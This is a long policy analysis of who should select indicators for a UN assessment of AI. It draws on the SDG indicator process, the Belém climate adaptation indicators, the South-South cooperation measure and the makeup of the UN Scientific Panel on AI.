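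An assessment without ranks or money would probably change speeches and strategies well before it changed laws or budgets. Even a famous ranking seems to have had only modest measured effects on rules. But the choice of indicators can still matter. In India, the index shaped the reforms of a government that already wanted to reform. An AI indicator could similarly guide a minister who has decided to spend money on AI but hasn't decided what to spend it on. A long list of indicators would have less influence, because the minister could pick whichever one matched the existing plan, as many governments did with the SDGs.

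## Whether governments, statisticians or independent scientists should choose

If a short list of indicators can guide how a minister spends money, governments will care who writes it. UN bodies divide that power in several ways. In the climate and biodiversity panels, governments set the scope and approve the summary. For the SDGs, national statisticians chose measures for goals that diplomats had written. In the UN Panel on AI, the experts decide alone.

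### One proposal under three models

| Step | Climate and biodiversity panels | SDG indicators | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments | Governments, through the goals and targets | The General Assembly in outline, then the members |
| Who drafts | Scientists | National statisticians, starting from UN agencies' proposals | The members |
| Who approves | Governments, for the summary | The Statistical Commission, then the General Assembly | The members |
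| Time taken | Six to seven years a cycle for climate, three for biodiversity | 28 months from the creation of the SDG indicator group to the General Assembly's adoption of the list | Less than five months for the first report |

Suppose a researcher proposes that an AI assessment track who owns the world's computing power, which would show how much of it American companies control in other countries. In a body like the IPCC, the climate panel, governments would first decide whether the report should cover ownership. If they agreed, scientists would assess the evidence and write the chapter, and governments would comment on the drafts. They would then review the summary line by line, and a government that disliked the figure could press the others to weaken or delete it. The figure would probably remain in the full report, but far fewer ministers are likely to read that than the summary.

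Under the SDG model, statisticians would check whether a proposed indicator of compute ownership fits a target that governments have agreed on. Governments have not agreed on one, so the proposal would probably fail before anyone discussed its method. In the UN Panel, the indicator would need only the members' support. Governments could not delete it, but they would not have endorsed it, and the United States could dismiss it as the opinion of 40 people.

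The main argument for giving governments a role is that they find it harder to disown a sentence later if they have approved it. But getting their approval takes time. It has also become harder in the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article that gives the cycle lengths above.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* describes a middle course, in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes of dissent. A two-thirds majority of the council could also amend the wording, or approve the report if consensus failed. A single objector therefore could not block a finding, but two thirds of the council could rewrite one that every scientist on the panel supported. The Group of 77 and China has more than two thirds of the UN's member states.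 If seats on the council matched UN membership and the bloc voted together, it could pass any amendment without a vote from any developed country.

### The 2025 negotiation over the UN Panel

Tony Oweke represented the Group of 77 and China in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, which published Oweke's account in June 2026. According to Oweke, the bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which to give the Panel guidance on administration and governance. The developed countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the Panel.

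The two sides agreed more readily on limiting the influence of technology companies. They also wanted to limit the influence of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funds. Oweke writes that some agencies lobby governments to adopt negotiating positions that would strengthen their own mandates and weaken those of other agencies.

Oweke was a party to this dispute, and the wording makes one side's request sound modest and the other side's resistance heated. No negotiator from a developed country appears to have published a reply. Global Partners Digital (2025), a civil society group that followed the talks, reported in June 2025 that negotiations on the final text remained difficult after the formal consultations had ended. This supports Oweke's account that the negotiations were hard, but does not confirm what each side wanted.

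The developed countries' motives can therefore only be inferred. They may have wanted to protect scientists from censorship, or expected to do well in an open competition for seats, or both. The developing countries' concern was also reasonable, because without a link to the Panel they depend on its members to notice what their governments need to know.

In the end, governments got a vote on the Secretary-General's list of members but no channel for giving guidance afterwards. Such a channel probably would not have served developing countries alone, because if Kenya or Bangladesh could use it, the United States and China could too. Either might have used it to argue against indicators of compute concentration.

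### Independence from governments and from companies

United Nations University (2025) compared scientific bodies on subjects from nuclear energy to biodiversity and recommended that they stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, but make their findings usable for decisions. An additional reason for independence in choosing AI indicators is that the United States and China, which have the most at stake in the figures, would sit in any plenary that approved them. If the plenary worked by consensus, either country could delay approval of a sentence.

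Experts who are independent of governments may not be independent of companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported that Secretary-General Guterres, when he presented the list of the panel's members, said they would serve independently of any "government, company, or institution". Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and adds that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

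Four members of the Panel draw salaries from companies whose products it assesses. They serve in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers, and can't outvote the other 36, but a conflict of interest can still affect the choice of indicators without anyone falsifying a figure. An engineer from a leading laboratory is well placed to explain why two companies' perplexity figures are not comparable, but should probably not help decide whether the Panel reports perplexity or a rival's capability index. United Nations University similarly recommends using the private sector's knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest.

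The resolution contains no rule for such a case. In the climate and biodiversity panels, the plenary of governments also decides the policy on conflicts of interest. The UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write their own policy for 40 experts, who meet mostly online and most of whom have little experience of the UN.

A week after the Panel released its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not yet shown its independence. The Panel's report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It doesn't give the amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is "not evidence of capture",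 but they want outsiders to have enough information to judge.

They also object that the Panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them, including METR's estimate of how fast task length doubles. METR is not a developer, so the objection is stronger for test scores that companies publish for their own systems.

Tucker and colleagues' most important criticism for the choice of indicators is that frontier AI and catastrophic risk get more prominence than the everyday harms of existing systems. They find that this emphasis mirrors the research of some of the Panel's best-known members. Without questioning those members' integrity, they object that readers can't tell whether the Panel judged these subjects the most important or simply had many members who study them.

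Tucker and colleagues call it unclear whether governments filter the text or whether the Panel sets its own agenda. The Panel does not appear to have answered the article, but Bengio had already told the General Assembly in June that the members chose the themes, and the UN says that it does not review or approve the findings. Those statements address government control fairly well, but they don't cover money or how the Panel weighed one theme against another.

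Other scientific bodies handle members' interests in different ways. The European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses them before meetings and in reports, and the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing members' interests in full, creating a committee that can exclude a member from a decision, and pooling funding so that no donor's money is tied to a particular report. They also recommend that the Panel publish how it ranks subjects and handles disagreements among members.

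They also want the Panel's scientific work clearly separated from its secretariat, which they say is in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, an office with its own policy mandate. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the secretariat role and had looked to a wider group of UN agencies. If both accounts are right, the office got the role despite governments' reluctance.

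The critics have connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and *Tech Policy Press*, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear in short notes beneath the article. The Panel could disclose at least as much about each of its members before the 2027 report.

### Statisticians who also represent a country

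The members of the SDG indicator group are experts who work for governments, so the group might look like a good compromise. Iversen (2023), in *Boundary experts*, examined how they managed that position in practice. Formally, diplomats had settled the political questions in the goals and targets and left the statisticians a technical task. But MacFeely (2018), in *The 2030 Agenda*, pointed out that whoever selects the indicators defines what the targets mean.

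Iversen studied how the statisticians, who came from national statistical offices, kept science and politics apart. The group accepted some political arguments as legitimate, such as claims about whether an indicator was relevant to a country, but treated open intervention by a government as unacceptable. Iversen concludes that each member faced "irresolvable tensions" between representing a country and upholding scientific standards.

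In practice, a forbidden political objection can be hard to distinguish from a permitted technical one. Suppose a minister doesn't want figures on deaths in police custody. The group would reject the minister's objection as a reason to drop the indicator, but if the country's statistician said that its records were too poor to support the indicator, the group would have to consider the argument, which might be true. Some governments did instruct members of the group to oppose sensitive indicators.

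Iversen proposes more varied bodies that include civil society and international organisations alongside national statisticians. These bodies would bring political disagreements into the open and consider a wider choice of methods. The proposal is an ideal reasoned from the study of one group, so it does not show that a varied body would choose better indicators. International organisations also already had considerable influence on the SDG list as custodian agencies, and full membership for the World Bank would have done little to help supporters of the Palma ratio. The case for including civil society is stronger, since campaigners helped to secure an indicator on deaths in conflict without a seat.

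The proposal would mean something different for AI, because the UN Panel already includes academics, company employees and people from civil society, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. The Panel has no formal role for national statistical offices, which would have to collect most figures on the use of AI or on a country's capacity. Their staff could warn the Panel early if a measure would be unaffordable or mean different things in different countries. They would have much less to contribute on task length, which no statistical office measures.

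### How governments rewrote the climate adaptation indicators

In the last two days of a conference in November 2025, governments replaced a list of indicators that experts had spent a year preparing. The list was for the global goal on adaptation, the part of the Paris Agreement about coping with climate change. Governments had set 11 targets for that goal in 2023, on subjects such as water, health and national planning, and then asked for indicators to track them.

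IIED's *From aspiration to application* (2026), by researchers who work with the poorest countries' negotiators, recounts the preparation. In September 2024, officials of the UN climate convention appointed 78 experts to cut about 10,000 candidate indicators to a usable number. Governments did not set a limit of 100 until that November, and over a year they issued more than 50 lines of guidance. They never settled whether the indicators were meant to add up progress worldwide, which requires uniform definitions, or to help each country learn from its own work, which does not.

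The experts delivered 100 indicators in September 2025 with no assurance that governments would adopt them. According to the *Summary Report of Expert Meeting* from the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the official who chaired one of their meetings stressed that governments would decide how to use the list.

When the conference opened in Belém, Brazil, developed countries seemed more willing to adopt the list. According to Down To Earth's *COP30*, Japan reminded the others that they had decided together to entrust the work to experts. The Arab Group opposed any single method for all countries. African negotiators objected most to the finance measures. Their lead coordinator, Kulthoum Omari Motsumi, said the list turned "a support obligation into a domestic spending requirement", as quoted in Pulse Kenya's *COP30 the major arguments as parties debate GGA indicators* (2025).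 The Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide climate finance. An indicator that counted what a poor country spent from its own budget could make it look responsible for the shortfall.

On 21 November the Brazilian presidency of the conference issued a new list of 59 indicators. The next day it declared the list adopted without calling on several delegations that had signalled they wanted to speak. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records the positions that governments took in the closing session.

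| Government or group | Position |
|---|---|
| Panama | The text came very late and erased two years of expert work, and its clause on finance was unacceptable |
| Uruguay, Argentina, Paraguay, Ecuador | Supported Panama and wanted further work to start from the experts' list |
| European Union | Could not accept the decision, because the indicators did not fit the mandate |
| Switzerland | The new list modified the experts' indicators, when governments should have selected from them |
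| Canada | Reporting would become more complex and less comprehensive |
| Sierra Leone | Many of the indicators were unusable, but work on them could continue |
| Russia | Objectors had had many chances to speak during the consultations |
| Saudi Arabia, India | Concerned about a precedent for renegotiating adopted decisions |
| African Group, least developed countries, and Brazil, South Africa, India and China as a group | Supported the presidency's way forward |

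The president suspended the session for more than an hour, then confirmed that the decision stood. The Latin American objectors sided with the EU on procedure, while most African countries, which had disliked the experts' list, were willing to work with its replacement, so governments did not divide simply into rich and poor.

People who followed the talks disagree about how much the list changed. Devex's *The 3 big outcomes of COP30's final plenary* quotes Debbie Hillier of the aid organisation Mercy Corps as saying that "only a handful" of the 59 indicators resembled the experts' proposals. *Next Steps for the Belém Adaptation Indicators* (2026), from the American climate policy centre C2ES, says that a number of indicators remained close to the originals and that governments had had concerns about the experts' list too. Both accept that the new list included indicators that were not on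 the experts' list.

The adopted wording has weaknesses. In the infrastructure target, governments promised to keep essential services running for everyone. One of the target's two indicators counts settlement-upgrading programmes that include adaptation measures, and the other counts infrastructure and settlements moved to safer places. Strengthening a power station where it stands would improve neither figure, unless the work was part of an upgrading programme.

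Another indicator is the level of poverty, "including as an outcome of adaptation actions where applicable". Poverty can fall for many reasons, and the phrase does not specify how statisticians should isolate the effect of a flood barrier. The experts are partly to blame for this kind of problem, because their water specialists had also reworded indicators to mention adaptation, knowing this would make cause and effect hard to establish.

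### What happened to the finance measures

The finance measures remained, in a weakened form. Three of the 59 indicators track finance, technology and capacity building, which the UN calls means of implementation. The finance indicator includes public money that developed countries provide and developing countries receive, so it partly meets the African objection. All three come under the target on carrying out national plans, although Third World Network reported that one negotiating group had wanted such indicators for every target. The water experts had at one stage prepared four of their own on support and similar conditions, but none of the nine adopted water indicators covers finance.

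The decision also limits how the figures can be used. In the final text, contained in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), governments declare that the indicators create no new financial obligations, liability or compensation, which is the clause Panama rejected. Nobody may use the indicators as a condition for developing countries' access to climate funds either, so a fund cannot refuse a country money because its figures show little progress.

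Governments added that the indicators are not a basis for comparing countries and do not establish standardised methods worldwide. Yet they also want to use the indicators in the Paris Agreement's global stocktake. One country might count a water supply as climate-resilient if it survived the last flood, while its neighbour counts only supplies that engineers expect to withstand two degrees of warming. Both could report accurate percentages, but the average would mean very little.

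The same decision calls the experts' 100 indicators a "knowledge product" and asks for a new technical task force to work on definitions and methods for the 59. A year later, governments had still not agreed who would sit on it. UNFCCC's draft *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), dated 19 November, contains three options for the membership. In two of them, the UN's five regional groups, the least developed countries and the small island states would nominate all 26 experts. In the third, they would nominate 19, and officials could add up to 11 recommended by UN bodies and other outside organisations. The draft also describes the task force's future output as "knowledge products".

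Governments adopted a decision on the adaptation goal at that conference, in Antalya, Turkey, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that they did not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation finance. An indicator for adaptation finance has therefore existed for a year without an agreed amount to compare it with.

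Belém shows the risk of having experts draft a list of AI indicators and governments approve it. Much depends on whether governments may reword the indicators. If they may only accept an indicator, delete it or send it back with reasons, they keep political control and the experts remain responsible for the method. In effect, Switzerland objected that the presidency had ignored this distinction between approving indicators and rewording them. The drawback of such a rule is that governments may delete a measure they can't soften. But outsiders can easily see a deletion, while few people will notice that "where applicable" has made an indicator impossible to calculate.

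### A short core list

The most common compromise is a short core list that every country would use, with other measures left optional or provisional. The SDG statisticians recommend something similar for the post-2030 goals. IIED advises governments to test a small subset of the 59 adaptation indicators before defending or rejecting the whole list. Under the Antalya draft, experts would sort all 59 by how mature their methods are.

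A core list of a dozen AI measures would cost far less to produce than a set of 230, and a small team could keep it up to date. Supporters of a measure that isn't ready would have a reason to develop it instead of blocking everyone else's. Governments that distrust a common list might accept a few figures more readily than a full set.

The obvious test for whether an indicator belongs in the core is readiness, meaning a sound method and regular data, much like the tiers of the SDG list. The political effect of this test depends on who has been collecting data, even though the test appears neutral. OECD's *What was agreed in Belém and why does it matter?* (2026) suggests that countries start by testing the adaptation indicators that cover finance and other support, because they already report such information. In climate policy, some of the most disputed measures are therefore among the easiest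 to use. AI has no comparable reporting on support between countries, so a readiness test would probably give a different result.

| Candidate measure | What exists now | Probable place under a readiness test |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI agents can complete | METR's published series | Core |
| Share of people online | Regular national and UN figures | Core |
| Computing power by location | A dataset covering 10–20% of world capacity | Provisional |
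| Failure of safeguards in different languages | Separate tests with no common series | Provisional |
| AI support that developing countries receive | No comparable figures | Optional or provisional |
| Power of regulators to investigate the state's own AI | No comparable figures | Optional |

These placements are inferences from the state of the data, and a determined agency could change some of them within a few years. For now, the core would have one measure of frontier risk and one of access. It would exclude benefit-sharing, which several members of the Group of 77 and China have asked for. The group's negotiators would have good reason to object that METR's measure is ready because donors paid for it, while nobody has yet paid for a measure of benefit-sharing.

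One solution is to reserve places in the core list by subject. The list might have two places each for frontier risk, access and capacity, shared benefits, and concentration, whether or not good measures exist. An empty place would appear in every report with a note on what is missing. This would postpone the choice of method without conceding that the subject is secondary. It would also require governments to agree on the subjects, which is roughly what the consultations before September 2027 are supposed to achieve.

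Optional measures have a different weakness, which is that governments tend to report what makes them look good. Mostly countries with little to hide would report on an optional indicator of police use of AI. Provisional measures are better in this respect if somebody must decide by a fixed date whether to adopt, change or drop them. The adaptation indicators have a review scheduled for 2029, but C2ES notes that governments could bring it forward or delay it.

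Setting a date also achieves little unless someone is responsible for the work. By 2020 every SDG indicator had a method, largely because each had an agency responsible for producing one. If an AI assessment lists the support developing countries receive as a provisional indicator, without naming an organisation or budget to measure it, the indicator will probably still be provisional ten years later.

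## Whether participation by the Global South changes the result

The SDGs already contain an indicator, 17.3.1, of the support that developing countries receive. It has organisations responsible for it, and developing countries wrote part of its method. Its history is the best available test of whether participation by the Global South changes what the world measures.

A country can participate in four ways. Its government can attend meetings or hold a seat on the body that makes the decision, its experts can help draft the method that determines what counts, and its statistical office can supply data. A country can do any one of these without the others, so every country could attend the meetings while the methods and data still come from only a few.

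### How Southern countries defined their own aid

In target 17.3, governments promised to raise additional money for developing countries "from multiple sources". One source is South-South cooperation, the UN's term for developing countries sending each other experts, medicines, scholarships and loans. According to UNCTAD's *Outcome document of the sub-group on South-South cooperation*, governments had not agreed on a definition of the term, and some had reservations about putting a monetary value on things such as shared knowledge. The disagreement had kept countries from reporting on the indicator the target had at the time.

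Measuring contributions in dollars instead of hours can change how they compare. Suppose an Indian engineer and a German engineer each spend 100 hours giving the same advice to a ministry in Tanzania. Their contributions are equal when counted in hours. In dollars, the Indian engineer's work counts as $2,000 at $20 an hour, while the German engineer's counts as $10,000 at $100 an hour.

In March 2020 the UN Statistical Commission backed a working group on measuring development support. It had 21 member states from all regions and co-chairs from Norway and Colombia, and it met online fifteen times between May 2020 and November 2021, according to the IAEG-SDGs' *Working Group on Measurement of Development Support*. The group could have adopted an existing method from total official support for sustainable development (TOSSD), a dataset hosted by the OECD that had its own way of measuring in-kind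 technical help. People who worked on TOSSD presented it at a meeting in October 2020. At that meeting Mexico, supported by Russia, proposed a separate subgroup on South-South cooperation, and the working group agreed.

Ten developing countries joined the subgroup: Brazil, China, Colombia, Cuba, Egypt, Ghana, India, Mexico, South Africa and Tanzania. India was the chair and UNCTAD was the secretariat. The OECD and Russia took part only as observers. Brazil and Mexico drafted a table of the kinds of help to count, and China helped to revise it. India responded "without diluting its stand", in the words of the outcome document. The subgroup settled on three groups:

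| Group | What it covers | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A: financial | Loans, grants, payments to development banks | Money |
| B: non-financial, priced | Scholarships, training, experts' time, donated goods | Money |
| C: non-financial, not priced | The same kinds of help as group B | Hours, people, tonnes, projects |

Each country can therefore choose whether to put a price on its in-kind help. This settled the disagreement, but hours and tonnes cannot be added together, so world totals in dollars leave out whatever a country reports in group C. Two countries that give identical help can also appear in different groups.

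The draft did not settle how to count loans. Its list of items has a provider report the full amount of a loan, but its glossary counts only the concessional part, which is the value of the discount compared with a commercial loan. A $100 million loan with a 35% discount would count as $100 million under the list and $35 million under the glossary.

The Commission adopted the new indicator in March 2022, 22 months after the working group first met. *Capacity development and pilot testing plans* (Peltola, 2022) records statements of support from the Group of 77 and China and from many individual countries. The Commission also wanted UNCTAD to be a custodian of the indicator alongside the OECD, and wanted Southern countries to lead further work on the method. This gave UNCTAD, which has a mandate to support developing countries, a custodian's power over definitions and data for this part of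 the indicator. Luiza Lopes, a Brazilian ambassador, called the framework "made by the South for the South", according to UNOSSC, the UN's office for South-South cooperation.

Taking part in the drafting seems to have mattered more than having a seat on the working group. Mexico needed a seat to propose the subgroup, but the working group already had members from every region and would probably have relied on the OECD's method without the subgroup.

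It is less clear that the drafters represented the whole South. Tanzania was the only one from the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies, while China, India and Brazil are large providers of aid. Cuba worried that too few Southern countries had had a say and objected when the subgroup closed. UNCTAD then promised to brief the Group of 77.

### Four years without Southern data

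Most developing countries were not ready to use the definition they now had. Of the 80 that responded to an UNCTAD survey, 60 asked for immediate help to start collecting data, according to the International Forum on TOSSD's *TOSSD 2022 data builds indicator 17.3.1*. The Forum, which the OECD hosts, now runs the TOSSD dataset.

China and India did not report to that dataset for 2022, as the International Forum on TOSSD's *Experience in TOSSD reporting on 2022 activities* (2024) shows. The New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded, had reported before but stopped because of internal or capacity problems. Reporting often depends on a few people in each agency, so it can end when one of them leaves.

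However, even complete reporting to the OECD-hosted dataset would not have put Southern aid into the indicator. Developing countries had won control of the definition, which in effect delayed the inclusion of their own aid in the figures. Because UNCTAD was now responsible for South-South cooperation, the Forum removed Southern providers' figures from the data it submitted. It left out 19 providers for 2022, including Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, although their figures remain public in the Forum's own database. For 2024 it left out 23, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), so the official total of $419.6 billion for that year contains no South-South cooperation.

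Countries have since begun reporting. By 2025 four had submitted preliminary data and eleven were testing the method, according to UNCTAD's *Development financing*. In 2026 UNCTAD released the indicator's first data, which came from nine countries. By then 66 countries had asked for UNCTAD's support. All nine reporting countries are in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to UNCTAD's *Measuring South–South Cooperation is critical to achieving sustainable development*. Six years after the working group first met, the indicator still has no South-South data from an African or Asian provider.

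The new data hardly affect the total. Brazil reported $159 million for 2022 and Mexico $43 million. All the other sources in the indicator came to about $342 billion that year, so adding both countries would raise the total by roughly 0.06%. China would probably change it far more, because it lends on a much larger scale.

Group C has made a bigger difference. Argentina and Uruguay report only unpriced help, so a measure in dollars would have recorded their contributions as zero. About one in nine activities across the nine countries has no price.

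Providers may like the geographic breakdown less. On average, 84% of the priced support stayed in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the least developed countries received only 9%, partly because Haiti is the only such country in the region.

An indicator of AI support could reuse much of this framework, which already covers training, scholarships, equipment and experts' time. But the framework counts only help given through official channels, so the indicator would leave out gifts from companies.

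### Influence without a seat

Developing countries and campaigners have also changed indicators without drafting the method. Civil society groups helped get indicator 16.1.2, on deaths in armed conflict, onto the SDG list, although they had no seat in the SDG indicator group and at first had little chance to speak. According to the IAEG-SDGs review, civil society, academics and companies had to make prepared joint statements at the end of each session in the early meetings. An organisation that disagreed with the others could not express its view, and none of these groups could respond to what the statisticians had just discussed. National statistical offices outside the group also had a limited part in the meetings, and some relied on a member from their region to consult them.

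The statisticians call 16.1.2 "difficult but essential" and say sustained engagement by civil society helped get it included. They don't claim that it would otherwise have been left out. Three of the experts who worked on the review came from stakeholder organisations, which have an interest in showing that their engagement mattered. Pressure from civil society also differs from participation by the Global South, since a campaign group in London may speak for people in Yemen without giving Yemen's statistical office any say in how to count deaths.

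Participation by the Global South has had mixed results. The Group of 77 and China had many seats when governments wrote Goal 10 but did not get a target on income gaps between countries. In Belém, African governments could withhold their approval from the adaptation indicators, and the finance measure that governments adopted partly met their objection. Participation therefore seems to matter most when participants can refuse to approve the result, a power that no single member of the UN Panel has.

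### Attendance in Geneva

The Global Dialogue gives every government "an equal seat", according to ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. Most governments took part. The co-chairs' summary lists delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives lower figures, 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The figures may measure different things, such as registrations and in-person attendance.

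UNCTAD's finding that 118 countries are missing from discussions on AI governance is better evidence about earlier and smaller gatherings, such as the Bletchley summit, than about the UN's own meetings. It seems to conflict with the figures above, but UNCTAD published it in April 2025 (UN Geneva, 2025), before the UN Panel or the Dialogue existed. The UN has 193 member states, so if all 163 delegations in Geneva came from member states, at most 30 members were absent and at least 88 of the 118 attended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still cited the figure in the present tense in July 2026.

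It is hard to show that attendance changed anything. The co-chairs' call for "capacity, not access alone" matches what many developing countries had asked for, but the UN Panel had already used almost the same words as a section title in the report it published five days before the meeting opened. None of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence is an indicator. At an event straight after the Dialogue, participants from civil society, companies and universities asked for more openness about how its agenda is set, and for inclusion "beyond symbolic participation".

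### The UN Panel's members by region

The United Nations lists the nationality of all 40 members of the Panel. Sorted by the UN's regional groups, they compare with the membership of the UN as follows:

| Regional group | Panel members | Share of seats | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
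| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% |

"Others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and, for elections, Türkiye. This group has two and a half times as many seats as its share of countries would give it. Africa's share of the seats roughly matches its share of the world's population, while Asia has more than half of the world's people but only a quarter of the seats. The limit of two members per nationality makes Asia's shortfall hard to correct, because so many people in Asia live in China and India.

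Half of the members are nationals of developing countries, if Singapore and the United Arab Emirates count as developing. But four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America: Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt in Zurich, and Rita Orji of Nigeria in Canada. They can still know their own countries, and Bissyandé also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso, but their posts suggest that the money and laboratories for their research are abroad.

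Four members come from the least developed countries, but only Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, appears to have her main post in one of those countries. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, for example, leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. No member is from a Pacific island state.

### Comparing the Panel's report with the Safety Report

The UN Panel's report differs in content from the International AI Safety Report, which has a single chair and advisers from about 30 countries, as would be expected if wider membership changes what a report covers. Both cover dangerous capabilities and the loss of control over AI, but the UN Panel's report also devotes a whole domain to science, health, education and agriculture. It describes an AI tool that helps health workers in Rwanda by translating to and from Kinyarwanda, and warning systems that trigger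 food aid before a harvest fails. It also notes that small farms produce 30% of the world's food, and that AI systems for agriculture have to suit the people who run them. The UN Panel's report covers bias, privacy and the environment as well, which the Safety Report dropped in 2026.

The comparison can't prove that membership caused the difference, because the two reports had different instructions. A panel of 40 Europeans told to cover opportunities would also have had to write about benefits. The Safety Report's history also suggests that instructions affect coverage, since the report dropped bias, privacy and the environment when its scope narrowed, although its chair stayed the same.

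The references in the Panel's report give a little more evidence. The report takes its estimate that over 1,000 languages are ready for AI from a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, a Finnish member of the Panel who works at Cambridge. It also cites a paper on AI in African languages by Tuka Alhanai, the member from the United Arab Emirates, and colleagues. Members may therefore affect the report's content through what they study, and they need not be African to study African languages. Two papers out of nearly 400 references can't establish a pattern, though they fit the complaint by Tucker and colleagues that the report's emphasis mirrors its members' research.

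A better test may come after February 2029, when the current members' term ends. If the next Panel has the same mandate but different members, readers can compare the two Panels.

### Different measures for different Southern countries

The subgroup on South-South cooperation had only ten members, and they could not agree on a single way to count it. A list of AI indicators would have to suit countries that differ even more.

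| Situation | Examples | A measure that would probably suit it | A measure that would suit it badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an AI industry | China, India | AI models built at home | Number of users, whoever built the model |
| Hosts large data centres | Brazil, South Africa | Computing power by location | Computing power by owner |
| Is a small state | Cabo Verde, Saint Kitts and Nevis | Computing power its researchers can use, including abroad | Computing power within its borders |
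| Is among the least developed | Burkina Faso, Uganda | Share of people online, support received | AI use among people already online |

These preferences are inferred from each country's situation. India came closest to stating one when it defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

The choice of denominator for measuring AI use matters a great deal for the least developed countries. Only 34% of their people were online in 2025, compared with nearly three quarters of the world's population, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Partnerships for the Goals*. If 30% of internet users use AI in two countries, one with 34% of its people online and the other with 90%, then the share of the whole population using AI is about 10% in the first country and 27% in the second.

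Countries that host data centres may want the assessment to track computing power, because a high figure helps to attract investors, and electricity and water use, because those figures help a government bargain with the companies that come. The UN Panel found that AI's environmental effects fall disproportionately on the global South.

Small states have another reason to prefer a short list. Compiling an indicator takes almost as much staff time in Cabo Verde as in India, and Cabo Verde has far fewer statisticians.

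The Group of 77 and China could resolve such differences as the subgroup did, by letting each country choose how to report. That would make agreement easier, but countries' figures would be harder to compare. For example, if a country that hosts data centres reported the computing power located there, and a small state reported the computing power its researchers can use, nobody could rank the two figures or add them up.

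### Seats without evidence

A sceptic could argue that participation by the Global South matters little while the evidence on AI and the capacity to test it are in rich, English-speaking countries. The UN Panel's findings are good support for this view. It found that economic studies of AI are biased towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and that policy based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. Neither result would help a minister in Ghana judge how AI will affect market traders.

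Panel members can't fill such gaps by reviewing existing research, and much of the money for new research is far from the Global South. According to UN Geneva, 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40% of the world's private spending on research and development.

China is an exception, since it isn't English-speaking but has plenty of AI research. Several Panel members have helped build some capacity elsewhere too. Leslie Teo leads SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. Balaraman Ravindran heads a centre for responsible AI in Madras.

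A change of method can also alter a result without new evidence. The Panel's report maps how well AI serves each country's languages, based on the datasets and models available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. A widely used language such as English or Arabic counts for a country only if at least half of its people speak it as their mother tongue. English therefore counts for Britain but not for Nigeria, where it is the official language but most people grow up speaking another, such as Hausa or Yoruba. If the mapmakers had used official languages, Nigeria would have scored as well as Britain.

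The map also gives each country the score of its best-served native language. India's score can be high because of Hindi, even if AI serves hundreds of its other languages badly. A Nigerian or Indian expert who helped draft the method could challenge both rules, and changing them would not require a laboratory.

The sceptic is therefore probably right about most of the numbers in the next few reports, because those numbers will come from whoever already collects them. The sceptic's argument is weaker on the choice of what to count. Southern countries defined South-South cooperation while most of them had no data on it, and their definition later determined what UNCTAD helped them collect.

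Collecting the data took much longer than agreeing on the definition, and it needed an organisation with money to train people. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes a global hub to build AI capacity and coordinate technical help, along with regional hubs run by developing countries. Either could train statisticians to measure AI, if governments paid for it. But official aid fell by a record 23.1% in 2025, and the UN Statistics Division reports that statistical work is already slowing in countries that have long relied on outside money. Requests to those countries for new figures on AI will go to offices that are struggling to pay for their existing surveys.
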